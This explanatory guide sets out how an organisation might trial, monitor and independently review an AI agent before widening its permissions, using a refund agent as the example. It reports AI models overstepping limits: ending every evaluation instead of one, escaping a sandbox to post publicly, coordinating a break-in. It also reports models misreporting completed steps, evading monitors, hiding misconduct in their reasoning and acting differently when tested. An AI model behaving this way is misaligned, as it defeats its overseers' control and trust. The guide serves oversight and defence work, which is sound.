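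If the refund agent works at an even pace around the clock, it handles about 30 tasks in two and a half hours, so with a $25 limit it could pay out at most $750. The retailer can shorten the delay by rehearsing the stop before the first day. An engineer would raise a false alarm on a planted case and measure the time until the agent's last action. The engineer should also check that refunds already in the queue don't go out, and that the employee on duty at night knows how to stop the agent.

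Rehearsals matter because alerts often arrive when few people are at work. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does not run urgent alerts around the clock for everything because of false alarms. Only alerts from training its most advanced models can wake someone at any hour. Others wait for working hours, and alerts for internal use of its coding agent are switched off. The company is developing a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

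The retailer could use the same default, an automatic pause, from the start. If staff read alerts only during office hours, one that arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday goes unread until 9 a.m. on Monday, and the agent handles about 750 more tasks in the meantime. An automatic pause would delay some refunds when the alarm is false.

### Anthropic's 24-hour window

Anthropic used a much shorter trial, lasting 24 hours, for Mythos Preview in February 2026. The company had previously let staff use a new model in agent tools as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory. It held Mythos Preview back from those tools, the first time it had done so, because the model was so much more capable than its predecessor. Only a small group could use the model during the trial, while specialists in security, alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and interpretability (how a model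 works internally) ran roughly a dozen assessments in parallel.

Anthropic says the assessments included automated conversations designed to provoke misconduct, checks on whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and a replay of a week's real requests to the company's coding agents. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal the company's encryption keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Research leaders received the results as a single recommendation to proceed.

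The team found no evidence that the model had harmful goals of its own. It refused to help with the thefts even under pressure, and it once told a user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. The early signs of trouble were that the model sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it hadn't, and that it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor flagging it.

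Staff began using the model widely on 24 February. Anthropic had observed a few dozen significant incidents by the time it published its account on 7 April. In one, a researcher asked an early version to end a single evaluation, and it ended every similar evaluation anyone at the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another early version put a colleague's internal technical material on a public website. Anthropic acknowledges that the 24-hour window missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in later monitored use.

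The company gives three reasons. Its automated tests could not easily imitate very long sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that the tests would have needed a great many such sessions to find them. Only a few people had access, which limited the variety of situations in which the model was used. A 24-hour deadline also encouraged the team to focus on the most blatant failures.

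Some of these behaviours occurred at low rates in later monitoring. A response here is one output from the model, and a long task can contain many.

| Behaviour | Rate in monitored internal use | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get round a restriction | Under 0.01% of responses | Still present, but less |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% of responses | No clear case |
| Unauthorised transfer of data | Under 0.0002% of responses | Still present, very occasionally |
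| Covering up a breach | Under one in a million coding sessions | No clear case |

By the rule of three, a team would need at least 30,000 independent responses for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour from the first row, and at least 1.5 million for the second. A small group would struggle to produce that many in a day. Rates per response can also understate how many tasks are affected. If an agent produces 100 responses per task, a behaviour that occurs in one response in 10,000 affects almost 1% of tasks, which would be 20 tasks a week at the retailer.

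Nearly all the significant incidents, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic changed the training several times in response and believes that the final version is greatly improved, though it still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. How much weight to give "no clear case" depends on how much work the final version had done by then. The final version was a new configuration, so it would have needed its own trial under the seven-day rule.

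Seven days instead of one would have eased the deadline and produced more sessions, but would have added little variety if the same few people had been the only users. The company thinks the window was worthwhile and will repeat it, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools that staff use. For the retailer, a closer comparison is the six weeks of monitored use, when the serious incidents were discovered.

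### OpenAI's pause and return

OpenAI's long-running model followed a similar course, except that the company withdrew it for a time. According to OpenAI, staff noticed failures during limited internal use that the company's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models had generally stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way past it.

In one exercise, the model was told to post its results only in OpenAI's internal chat. Participants in the public benchmark it was working on were asked to post results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and then posted there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own record-breaking entries.

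OpenAI found that improving its models' scores on the tests it built from these failures also led to safer behaviour in real use. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and trained the new model to remember them better. After replaying a small set of the earlier situations with the new monitoring, the company restored limited access. Several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards.

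The replay is limited evidence because, as OpenAI points out, the model does not always attempt the same misconduct again, partly because its behaviour varies by chance and partly because the reconstructed environment is imperfect. A replay without a breach may therefore mean only that the model did something else that time. The retailer can reduce this uncertainty by replaying each case several times and counting only the runs in which the agent attempts the breach.

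thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, makes a broader objection. A developer who repeatedly patches the latest problem is, on this view, "sitting on a time bomb", because the patches deal with the failures that people have seen. OpenAI partly agrees, since it accepts that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Its answer is to keep access limited, monitor it closely and be ready to pause.

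That answer suits the refund agent, because its daily limit caps the losses. But a team that fixes a fault should also test the fix on variations of that fault. For example, if the retailer stops the agent from splitting a refund into two payments on one case, it should also test the agent with a planted customer who has two open cases.

### The Hugging Face replay

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent several days on the July break-in at Hugging Face and coordinated it on an unsanctioned message board. The break-in began during internal cyber-security evaluations, which OpenAI was not actively monitoring for misconduct.

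The company has since extended its monitoring to cover every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model uses tools, for models at least as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Diario TI describes four layers. After the inexpensive first check, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent can then examine the full history. For sensitive work, a last automated stage compares the transcript with network records and determines whether to alert a person. The most urgent alerts generally reach staff within 15 minutes.

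In October OpenAI reported that it had replayed the recorded behaviour from July through this system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. If staff had then taken as long to stop the agents as they did in September, they would still have stopped them more than a day before the breach.

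The replay is limited evidence because OpenAI ran it itself and nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had also redesigned its monitoring after this incident, so it would be surprising if the new system had missed it. If the alert had come on a Friday evening and waited for working hours, the 30 hours would have run out on Sunday. The September incident is better evidence of detection because it was new and the 15 minutes were real, although it involved a different kind of breach.

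OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but its October account did not give the detection rates as figures. Without them, outsiders can't calculate how strongly a month with no detected incidents at OpenAI suggests that none occurred, though they roughly could for Anthropic.

### Provoking failures

In all these trials, much of the evidence came from people doing their ordinary work. Shapira and colleagues instead invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make agents fail. Shapira's team set up six agents on isolated virtual machines, gave them email accounts, chat, storage and lasting memory, and put almost no restrictions on their tools. The invited researchers made ordinary requests, but they also pretended to be other people, planted misleading instructions and tried to exhaust the agents' resources.

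The paper documents 11 cases, in which agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, damaged the systems they were working on, and passed unsafe practices to one another. It also reports some failed attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help fake an email's sender.

Two weeks of observation would probably have found fewer of these problems, since most of them appeared only when someone tried to cause them. Provoking failures deliberately is an easy way to find out what can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often those failures would happen in normal use, and the study doesn't estimate that. Some of the failures also depended on powers the refund agent would lack, such as unrestricted control of a computer.

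The retailer can combine both approaches by having two people from the fraud department submit 40 staged cases from invented accounts while the agent serves real customers. The testers would pose as other customers in some cases, hide instructions in a complaint in others, and demand the same refund twice in others. The agent's team shouldn't know which cases are staged. A breach in a staged case should fail the week like any other breach, because the agent would presumably have done the same with a real customer.

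If the agent handles all 40 attacks correctly, the 95% upper bound on the share of such attacks that succeed is about 7%. That isn't low, but a week of ordinary cases can't establish even that bound. The retailer should count the attacks separately from the ordinary cases.

### Why a clean record can mislead

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it had monitored tens of millions of its coding agents' sessions over five months. According to SecurityBrief, no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 triggered a moderate one, and many of those came from the company's deliberate tests. If the monitoring caught every case, the rule of three would put a very low upper limit on the rate of the worst misconduct, because the record is so large. But the record provided no evidence about cyber-security evaluations, where the Hugging Face attack began four months later.

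Outside testers later found that about 10% of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The retailer can look for similar gaps by checking the payment service's own records for payments that don't match any monitored task.

Even if the monitoring system is otherwise complete, people can fail to report incidents. An employee who sees the agent draft a wrong refund may correct it without reporting it, because filling in a report takes longer. Reviewers can check for this using ordinary errors, which are common enough to estimate from a sample. If they read 100 random tasks and find five errors, they should expect roughly 100 errors in the week's 2,000 tasks. If employees logged only eight, they probably under-reported more serious events too.

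Employees who know a trial is under way may also be unusually careful. They may read each draft twice, or handle a difficult customer themselves to protect the agent's record. The retailer can compare the trial week with earlier weeks to see whether employees spent longer on each draft or handled more cases themselves.

Supervision usually becomes lighter once the trial is over. Anthropic found that as Mythos Preview proved reliable, its staff gave it wider access and intervened less often than they had with earlier models. An incident rate measured under careful supervision may therefore underestimate the rate in the months that follow.

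The agent may also behave differently during a trial. Anthropic estimates from the model's internal activity that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. When researchers suppressed this recognition, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effect on deception and power-seeking. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found signs that models recognise tests, which casts doubt on their own study's results.

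Real work is the best remedy available, which is why Anthropic relies mainly on evidence from internal use. The company acknowledges that such work is less varied and less hostile than its tests, so it may not reveal behaviour that appears only in extreme situations. The value of real work favours production trials over laboratory ones, but it also means that staged cases have to look real. The retailer could adapt them from old complaints, submit them at normal hours and avoid account names such as "Test Customer 4". The agent's instructions shouldn't mention the trial.

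Finally, a team can reduce the number of alerts without making the agent safer. According to Diario TI, OpenAI has observed that penalizing a model when its written reasoning reveals misconduct may teach it to hide the misconduct rather than stop. The company therefore doesn't change a model's reward when a monitor flags its behaviour.

Something similar could happen if the retailer's engineers kept rewriting the agent's instructions until its reasoning no longer triggered an alarm. The agent might still open strangers' records but stop mentioning it. The retailer should count incidents from the payments and record accesses themselves, and use the agent's stated reasons only as a clue to where to look.

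## Independent review and how it differs from self-certification

At the end of the monitored week, the refund agent's team can provide a log, a list of alerts and a measured detection rate. The team also wants the new permission, so someone else has to decide whether the evidence supports granting it. The rule requires reviewers who did not build the agent, do not gain from expanding its permissions and can refuse the expansion. Some common review arrangements meet these requirements much better than others.

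### Four ways to arrange a review

A team can certify its own agent, or the company can ask another of its units to review it or pay an outside firm to do so. In some industries, a body that a public authority has chosen or empowered reviews the agent. The table describes the usual form of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who selects and pays | Access | Scope | Freedom to publish | Power to refuse |
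|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification by the team | The team | Complete | The team decides | The company decides | Only the team can hold itself back |
| Another unit of the company | Senior management | Nearly complete | Management decides | Usually none outside the company | Yes, if management grants it |
| Paid outside firm | The company | Whatever the contract allows | The contract sets it | The contract sets it, often with redactions | Rare, since most firms only advise |
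| Body empowered by a public authority | The authority selects or approves it, and the company often pays | Whatever the law lets it demand | The law sets it | Varies, but the authority can usually see the findings | Common, by withholding a certificate |

An internal auditor can be more independent than an outside firm. If the agent's team picks a consultancy, pays its bill and decides whether to hire it again, the consultants have good reason to please the team. An internal auditor whose pay and promotion depend on the retailer's board has less reason to do so, and could therefore satisfy the independent review rule even though the consultants would not.

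Whether a review is independent also depends on who relies on it. The retailer's board can treat its auditor's approval as independent of the agent's team. A customer whose records the agent opens has only the retailer's word, so to that customer the retailer is certifying itself.

### The case for self-certification

The people who built the agent know it best, including which tools return unreliable results and which instructions they had to rewrite repeatedly. Outside reviewers start without this knowledge and may have little time to acquire it. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in at first had two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

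Self-certification is also fast and cheap. Suppose an outside review costs $15,000 and takes two weeks. The fee would be more than twice the $7,000 the agent could pay out in its first live week. Reviewing all three steps would cost $45,000 and add six weeks.

Independent review may also make it less clear who is responsible for safety. When an outsider signs the approval, the team may check less carefully because it expects the outsider to find any faults, and the outsider may assume that the team has already looked. If something goes wrong, each can blame the other. Anthropic tries to prevent this with its own outside evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that they do not reduce the company's accountability and that the safety of its models remains its responsibility.

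These are good reasons for the team to prepare the evidence and for the retailer to avoid an expensive review of a small step. But the team still has a reason to overlook borderline incidents. The retailer could let the team certify changes that give the agent no new power, such as wording corrections that pass a replay, and use an internal reviewer for the $25 step.

### What happens when the reviewed party pays

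The best evidence on how independent review differs from self-certification comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors and each plant chose and paid its own. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator to test another arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years.

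Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers remeasured some of the chimneys to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

A suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit at plants that still chose their own auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new system then reduced their pollution, and the reductions came mainly from those that had polluted most.

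The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than an agent's conduct. Still, the auditors under the old system were dishonest about the readings even though they were outside professionals with official duties. For the retailer, this suggests not letting the agent's team choose or pay the reviewer, and having a second person check part of the reviewer's work.

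The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a public authority's review can become partly self-certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf, because they know the aircraft and the agency lacks the staff to check everything itself. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

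The US House transportation committee investigated the certification and published its final report in 2020. It found cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to pass on important safety information. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists at Boeing's request.

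Aviation authorities had delegated work like this for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation can work. But although the Boeing employees had an official power to withhold approval, many evidently found it hard to use against their employer. A retailer that gives an internal reviewer the power to refuse should also give the head of the agent's team no say in that reviewer's pay, promotion or next assignment.

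### Internal reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI uses internal reviews for a decision similar to expanding an agent's permissions. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's progress into research in isolated environments, practical use by employees, and release outside the company. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. At each stage, the company considers whether its protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access.

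OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group, made up of company leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards that the company's leadership can approve or reject. The board committee has more power. OpenAI made it an independent oversight body in 2024, with the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*.

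OpenAI has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That is some evidence that internal reviews can delay a valuable product, although OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether the advisory group, the board committee or the executives insisted on the delay. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control" at OpenAI and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

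A company can also reorganise its internal reviewers. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders had no easy way to check which account was right. The retailer could require its board's consent before anyone replaces or reassigns a reviewer while a permission request is open.

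Anthropic's 24-hour window for Mythos Preview was also an internal review, and the specialists who ran it had access that few outsiders could have obtained so quickly. Internal reviewers seem to have the advantage whenever the main problem is getting the evidence, but they are in a weaker position when the main problem is that the conclusion is unwelcome.

### A pilot review by outsiders

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried a closer kind of outside review at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never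 left the premises.

Two outside reviewers found several ways agents could have avoided the company's monitoring or security limits in three weeks of work. This suggests that outsiders with good access can find weaknesses that a capable internal team has missed.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators, METR and Redwood, could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

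A deployment gate would have a serious gap if it accepted repairs without verifying them. Suppose the retailer's reviewers refuse to expand the agent's permissions because an alarm misses most cases in which the agent opens strangers' records. A week later, the team says the alarm now works. The reviewers should replay the missed cases themselves, and add a few that the team has never seen, before the new observation period begins.

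The pilot also assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. When the summary appeared in October, the findings described an older system. A review of the refund agent will have the same problem if the team keeps changing the agent during the review. The team should keep the configuration fixed until the decision on permissions.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

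In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to allow embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Embedded evaluators can follow a model's training, question staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, while an ordinary outside tester receives a finished model and reports how it performed.

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

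The companies already had a large commercial relationship. They run a joint business group, and Anthropic has said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that an independent evaluator should not belong to an AI developer, have other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on the findings.

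Accenture doesn't appear to meet the condition about other business. It earns money by helping clients use AI, including Claude, so a report that frightened those clients could hurt its sales. That doesn't prove its evaluators will be lenient, and in October the work was still at an early stage. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a narrower test, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture might pass that test and still fail the one in the letter.

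METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which strengthens its claim to financial independence. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. People who can evaluate advanced models often know one another, and an evaluator with no connections to the industry might lack the necessary expertise. A reasonable response is to disclose personal ties and exclude reviewers with a direct stake.

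Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto the findings, but it can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have more limited arrangements. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

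OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research will put six people in the company for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a research lab, will assess the quality of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

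| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood in the OpenAI pilot | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | A broad summary, with redactions they could not independently disclose |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Without approval, subject to redactions METR can publicly challenge |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Only with approval |
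| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports that can explain how redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and staff | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Critics say OpenAI's terms fall far short of the promised employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

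OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Apollo's terms do include useful protections. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told the evaluators, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

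Mother Jones rejects the word "independent" because in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the evaluation team and chooses the staff they may question. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to check its judgement against other accounts, but the published terms largely support its description of the restrictions. These limits still allow real investigations, but the resulting reports are best read as answers to narrow questions that OpenAI helped choose.

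The dispute has mostly been about what evaluators may see and publish. None of these agreements appears to let an evaluator stop a release. OpenAI's board committee has that power but belongs to the organisation it oversees. The seven-day rule requires reviewers who are independent and have the power to refuse, and none of these arrangements clearly provides both. A retailer can grant this more easily because its reviewers would be delaying a refund feature, not a flagship product worth billions of dollars.

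### What rules require

The EU's AI Act allows both self-certification and outside assessment for the systems it classes as high-risk. For most of them, including systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, the provider checks its own documentation and quality controls and signs a declaration. An outside body designated by a member state must assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already needed outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The provider usually chooses and pays that body, but the body can refuse a certificate.

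A permission change could occasionally trigger a new assessment, because the Act requires one when a high-risk system is substantially modified. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Giving a system that only ranked job applicants permission to reject them might qualify. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, and the EU has postponed these requirements.

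California legislators introduced two bills about AI reviewers in 2025. In its original form, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither proposal would require a retailer to get a review before giving its own agent a new permission.

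The White House accord of September 2026 commits six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes its four embedded assessments as part of meeting that commitment. But the accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). It concerns the developers' safety controls, so it doesn't cover the retailer's decision either.

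The retailer has to write the review requirement into its own policy. The finance department could then enforce it by controlling the refund limit in the payment service and changing that limit only after receiving the reviewers' signed decision.

### Reviewing the refund agent

Suppose the agent has spent its week drafting refunds, and the team requests permission for it to issue refunds of up to $25. The board appoints an internal auditor and an engineer from the warehouse systems department to review the request. Neither built the agent or has a bonus that depends on it. The engineer also knows how long parcel scans take to reach the returns database, which nobody on the agent's team knew.

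#### The evidence file

The team prepares a file for the reviewers. It should include:

- the exact permission requested and the configuration observed
- the number of tasks of each kind, and the full logs
- every earlier attempt to qualify, including failed weeks
- all incidents and near misses, with the reason for each classification
- detection rates for each kind of incident
- results from the shadow run and staged attacks
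- the team's argument for the expansion, and the strongest argument against it.

A safety case, like those proposed for self-driving cars, is a useful model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats it as a goal, since AI systems are hard to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. The refund agent's safety case needs only a few pages, and the important part is explaining how the evidence supports the new permission.

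The reviewers start by checking that the file is complete. They get the number of tasks directly from the customer database and the payment service. If those systems show 2,000 tasks and the team's log contains 1,940, the reviewers need to find the other 60 before they read anything else.

The reviewers also speak to the employees who approve refunds, without the team's managers present, and ask about unreported mistakes. They should be free to use what they hear without asking the team's permission, because employees would otherwise soon learn to say little.

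#### Reading a sample of the logs

The reviewers choose the tasks themselves after the week ends, so that the team can't prepare the sample. They then read each task from the customer's message to the final action.

Suppose monitoring missed three incidents among the 2,000 tasks, and the reviewers read a random 200. Each incident has a 10% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is about 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. The reviewers have about a 27% chance of seeing at least one. If they recognise 80% of the incidents they read, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 22%.

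| Tasks read at random | Chance of including at least one of three missed incidents | Reading time at three minutes a task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 5 hours |
| 200 | 27% | 10 hours |
| 400 | 49% | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 88% | 50 hours |
| 1,300 | 96% | 65 hours |

A sample of 200 with no incidents is still useful evidence against common problems. If the week contained 30 missed incidents, the sample would include at least one about 96% of the time. To find rare incidents, the reviewers need to look where incidents are most likely.

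Suppose the agent opened strangers' records in all three missed incidents. The reviewers could search the database for every task in which the agent opened the records of someone other than the customer it was serving. If the search returns 45 tasks, they can read them all in a little over two hours and find all three incidents. Many of the other 42 tasks may be innocent, for example when a husband writes about his wife's order.

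Other good candidates are cases with several refunds, very long conversations, tasks where a safeguard blocked an action, complaints containing text that looks like instructions, and work done at night. The reviewers shouldn't rely on these searches alone, because each is designed around a problem somebody has already imagined. They might read 100 targeted tasks and 100 random ones, and replace the random sample with a larger one if it contains anything unexpected.

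Borrowing from the Gujarat experiment, the board could also have a third person reread 20 of the 200 tasks, without telling the reviewers in advance which 20. The check would take an hour and discourage the reviewers from skimming.

#### Classifying near misses again

The reviewers next classify the week's near misses and ordinary errors without seeing the duty manager's decisions, then compare their classifications with the manager's. Some disagreement is normal, since two careful people may differ on whether a blocked $31 refund was a simple mistake.

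The reviewers can learn more from the direction of the disagreements than from their number. Suppose they disagree with the duty manager on ten events, and the duty manager chose the milder category in nine. If both were equally strict, a result at least that lopsided in that direction would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The duty manager may have been under pressure, or may have understood the definitions differently. Either way, the reviewers should check the events that the duty manager dismissed as false alarms.

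The reviewers should discuss at length the nine misdirected refunds that employees stopped in the drafting week. They should ask how many were for $25 or less, what caused them, and whether the payment service would now block them by paying only to the original payment method. If it would, they should test that with a planted case.

#### Testing the stop mechanism

The reviewers then stop the agent themselves, without warning the team. OpenAI's Control Room, a system that can halt research jobs, gives an idea of what is possible. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model can produce output for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives an instruction to stop a job. If Control Room becomes unavailable, it denies all requests.

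The 35 seconds begin when a person or an automated system triggers the stop. In OpenAI's September incident, the model continued for hours after the first alert, so a fast switch would have helped only if someone had used it. The retailer's reviewers should therefore repeat the whole pre-trial rehearsal, both during office hours and on a night shift.

The reviewers should also disconnect the service that checks refund limits and submit a refund through the stand-in payment tool. If the refund goes through, the agent would have no refund limits during an outage, and the reviewers should refuse to approve the expanded permissions until the team fixes this.

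#### The written decision

The reviewers record their decision before the retailer changes any setting. If they approve, they specify the exact permission, such as refunds of up to $25 per case and $1,000 a day, and the configuration it applies to. They also record what they examined, what they could not, any disagreement between them, any conditions, and the date the permission expires.

A refusal should give reasons the team can act on, such as "Detection of improper record access is only 55%", because engineers may dispute a vague reason like "insufficient confidence". The team may correct factual mistakes in a draft, but the reviewers should keep the original version. METR accepted a similar arrangement for its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, while METR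 approved the final text.

The reviewers should send their decision directly to the board. If the head of the agent's team can overrule it, their review is only advisory. The board might keep the right to overrule a refusal, provided that it records the approval as an exception to the seven-day rule and gives its reasons.

This review would take two people roughly three or four days, including ten hours of reading. Reviewing a request for a $200 limit should take longer, and the retailer might bring in an outside specialist in payment fraud.

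### AI reviewers

An AI model could read all 2,000 tasks overnight, so the retailer wouldn't have to sample. If the model detected 60% of breaches and its mistakes were independent of one another, it would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one of three missed incidents, compared with 27% for two people reading a random sample of 200 tasks.

An AI reviewer's mistakes may be linked to the agent's, especially if both are built on the same model, just as the mistakes of other safeguards can be linked. The logs it reviews also contain customers' messages, so instructions that deceived the agent could deceive the reviewer too.

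The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows both the need for AI reviewers and their limits. The investigators had more material than they could have read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which helped them get through it. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' outputs often missed key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard to understand.

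The retailer could use an AI reviewer to choose tasks for people to read. It should run on a different model from the agent and have no permission to act on anything it reads. The human reviewers would measure its detection rate with planted cases, read everything it flags, and continue to read a random sample of what it passes. They would also decide whether to expand the agent's permissions, because an AI reviewer can't answer to the board for a mistake, and the team could keep adjusting its instructions until it approved.

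### Small firms

A shop with eight employees has no internal auditor, and the owner, who would have to approve expanding the agent's permissions, probably wants to expand them. But if the agent handles only 50 tasks a week, one person can read every task in two and a half hours, so the review doesn't have to rely on a sample.

The owner could pay an accountant or a freelance specialist to do the review for a fixed fee, paid in advance with no promise of further work. The fee would be the same whether or not the reviewer approved the new permissions. The company that sold the agent is a poor choice as the only reviewer because it may earn more when the agent does more, but it can still supply logs and explain them.

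Two shops could review each other's agents, but each would have a reason to be lenient. A trade association could avoid this by keeping a list of reviewers, assigning them at random and paying them from members' fees. This arrangement would copy two parts of the Gujarat system at little cost. It would also let reviewers learn from many similar agents, which no single shop could arrange.

An owner who can't find anyone suitable can continue to approve the refunds, which is probably less work than arranging a good review.

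## Deciding whether to expand, wait or withdraw permissions

Once the reviewers have signed their decision, the retailer knows how long the agent has worked, whether it had an incident and what the reviewers concluded. The retailer can then expand the agent's permissions, keep them unchanged while it gathers more evidence, or take some away.

### Why one failure is enough to refuse

Under the rule, one unmet condition stops an expansion. A retailer could instead assign points to each unmet condition. Suppose an incident adds 40 points, an unfavourable review 30 and too short a trial 30, and the retailer refuses the expansion at 50 points or more. An agent with only an unfavourable review scores 30 and an agent with only an incident scores 40, so both get the permission.

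Scoring the conditions with points goes wrong because each condition covers faults that the others miss. If the reviewers find that the alarm on customer records doesn't work, a clean log can't make up for that, since the broken alarm may be why the log is clean.

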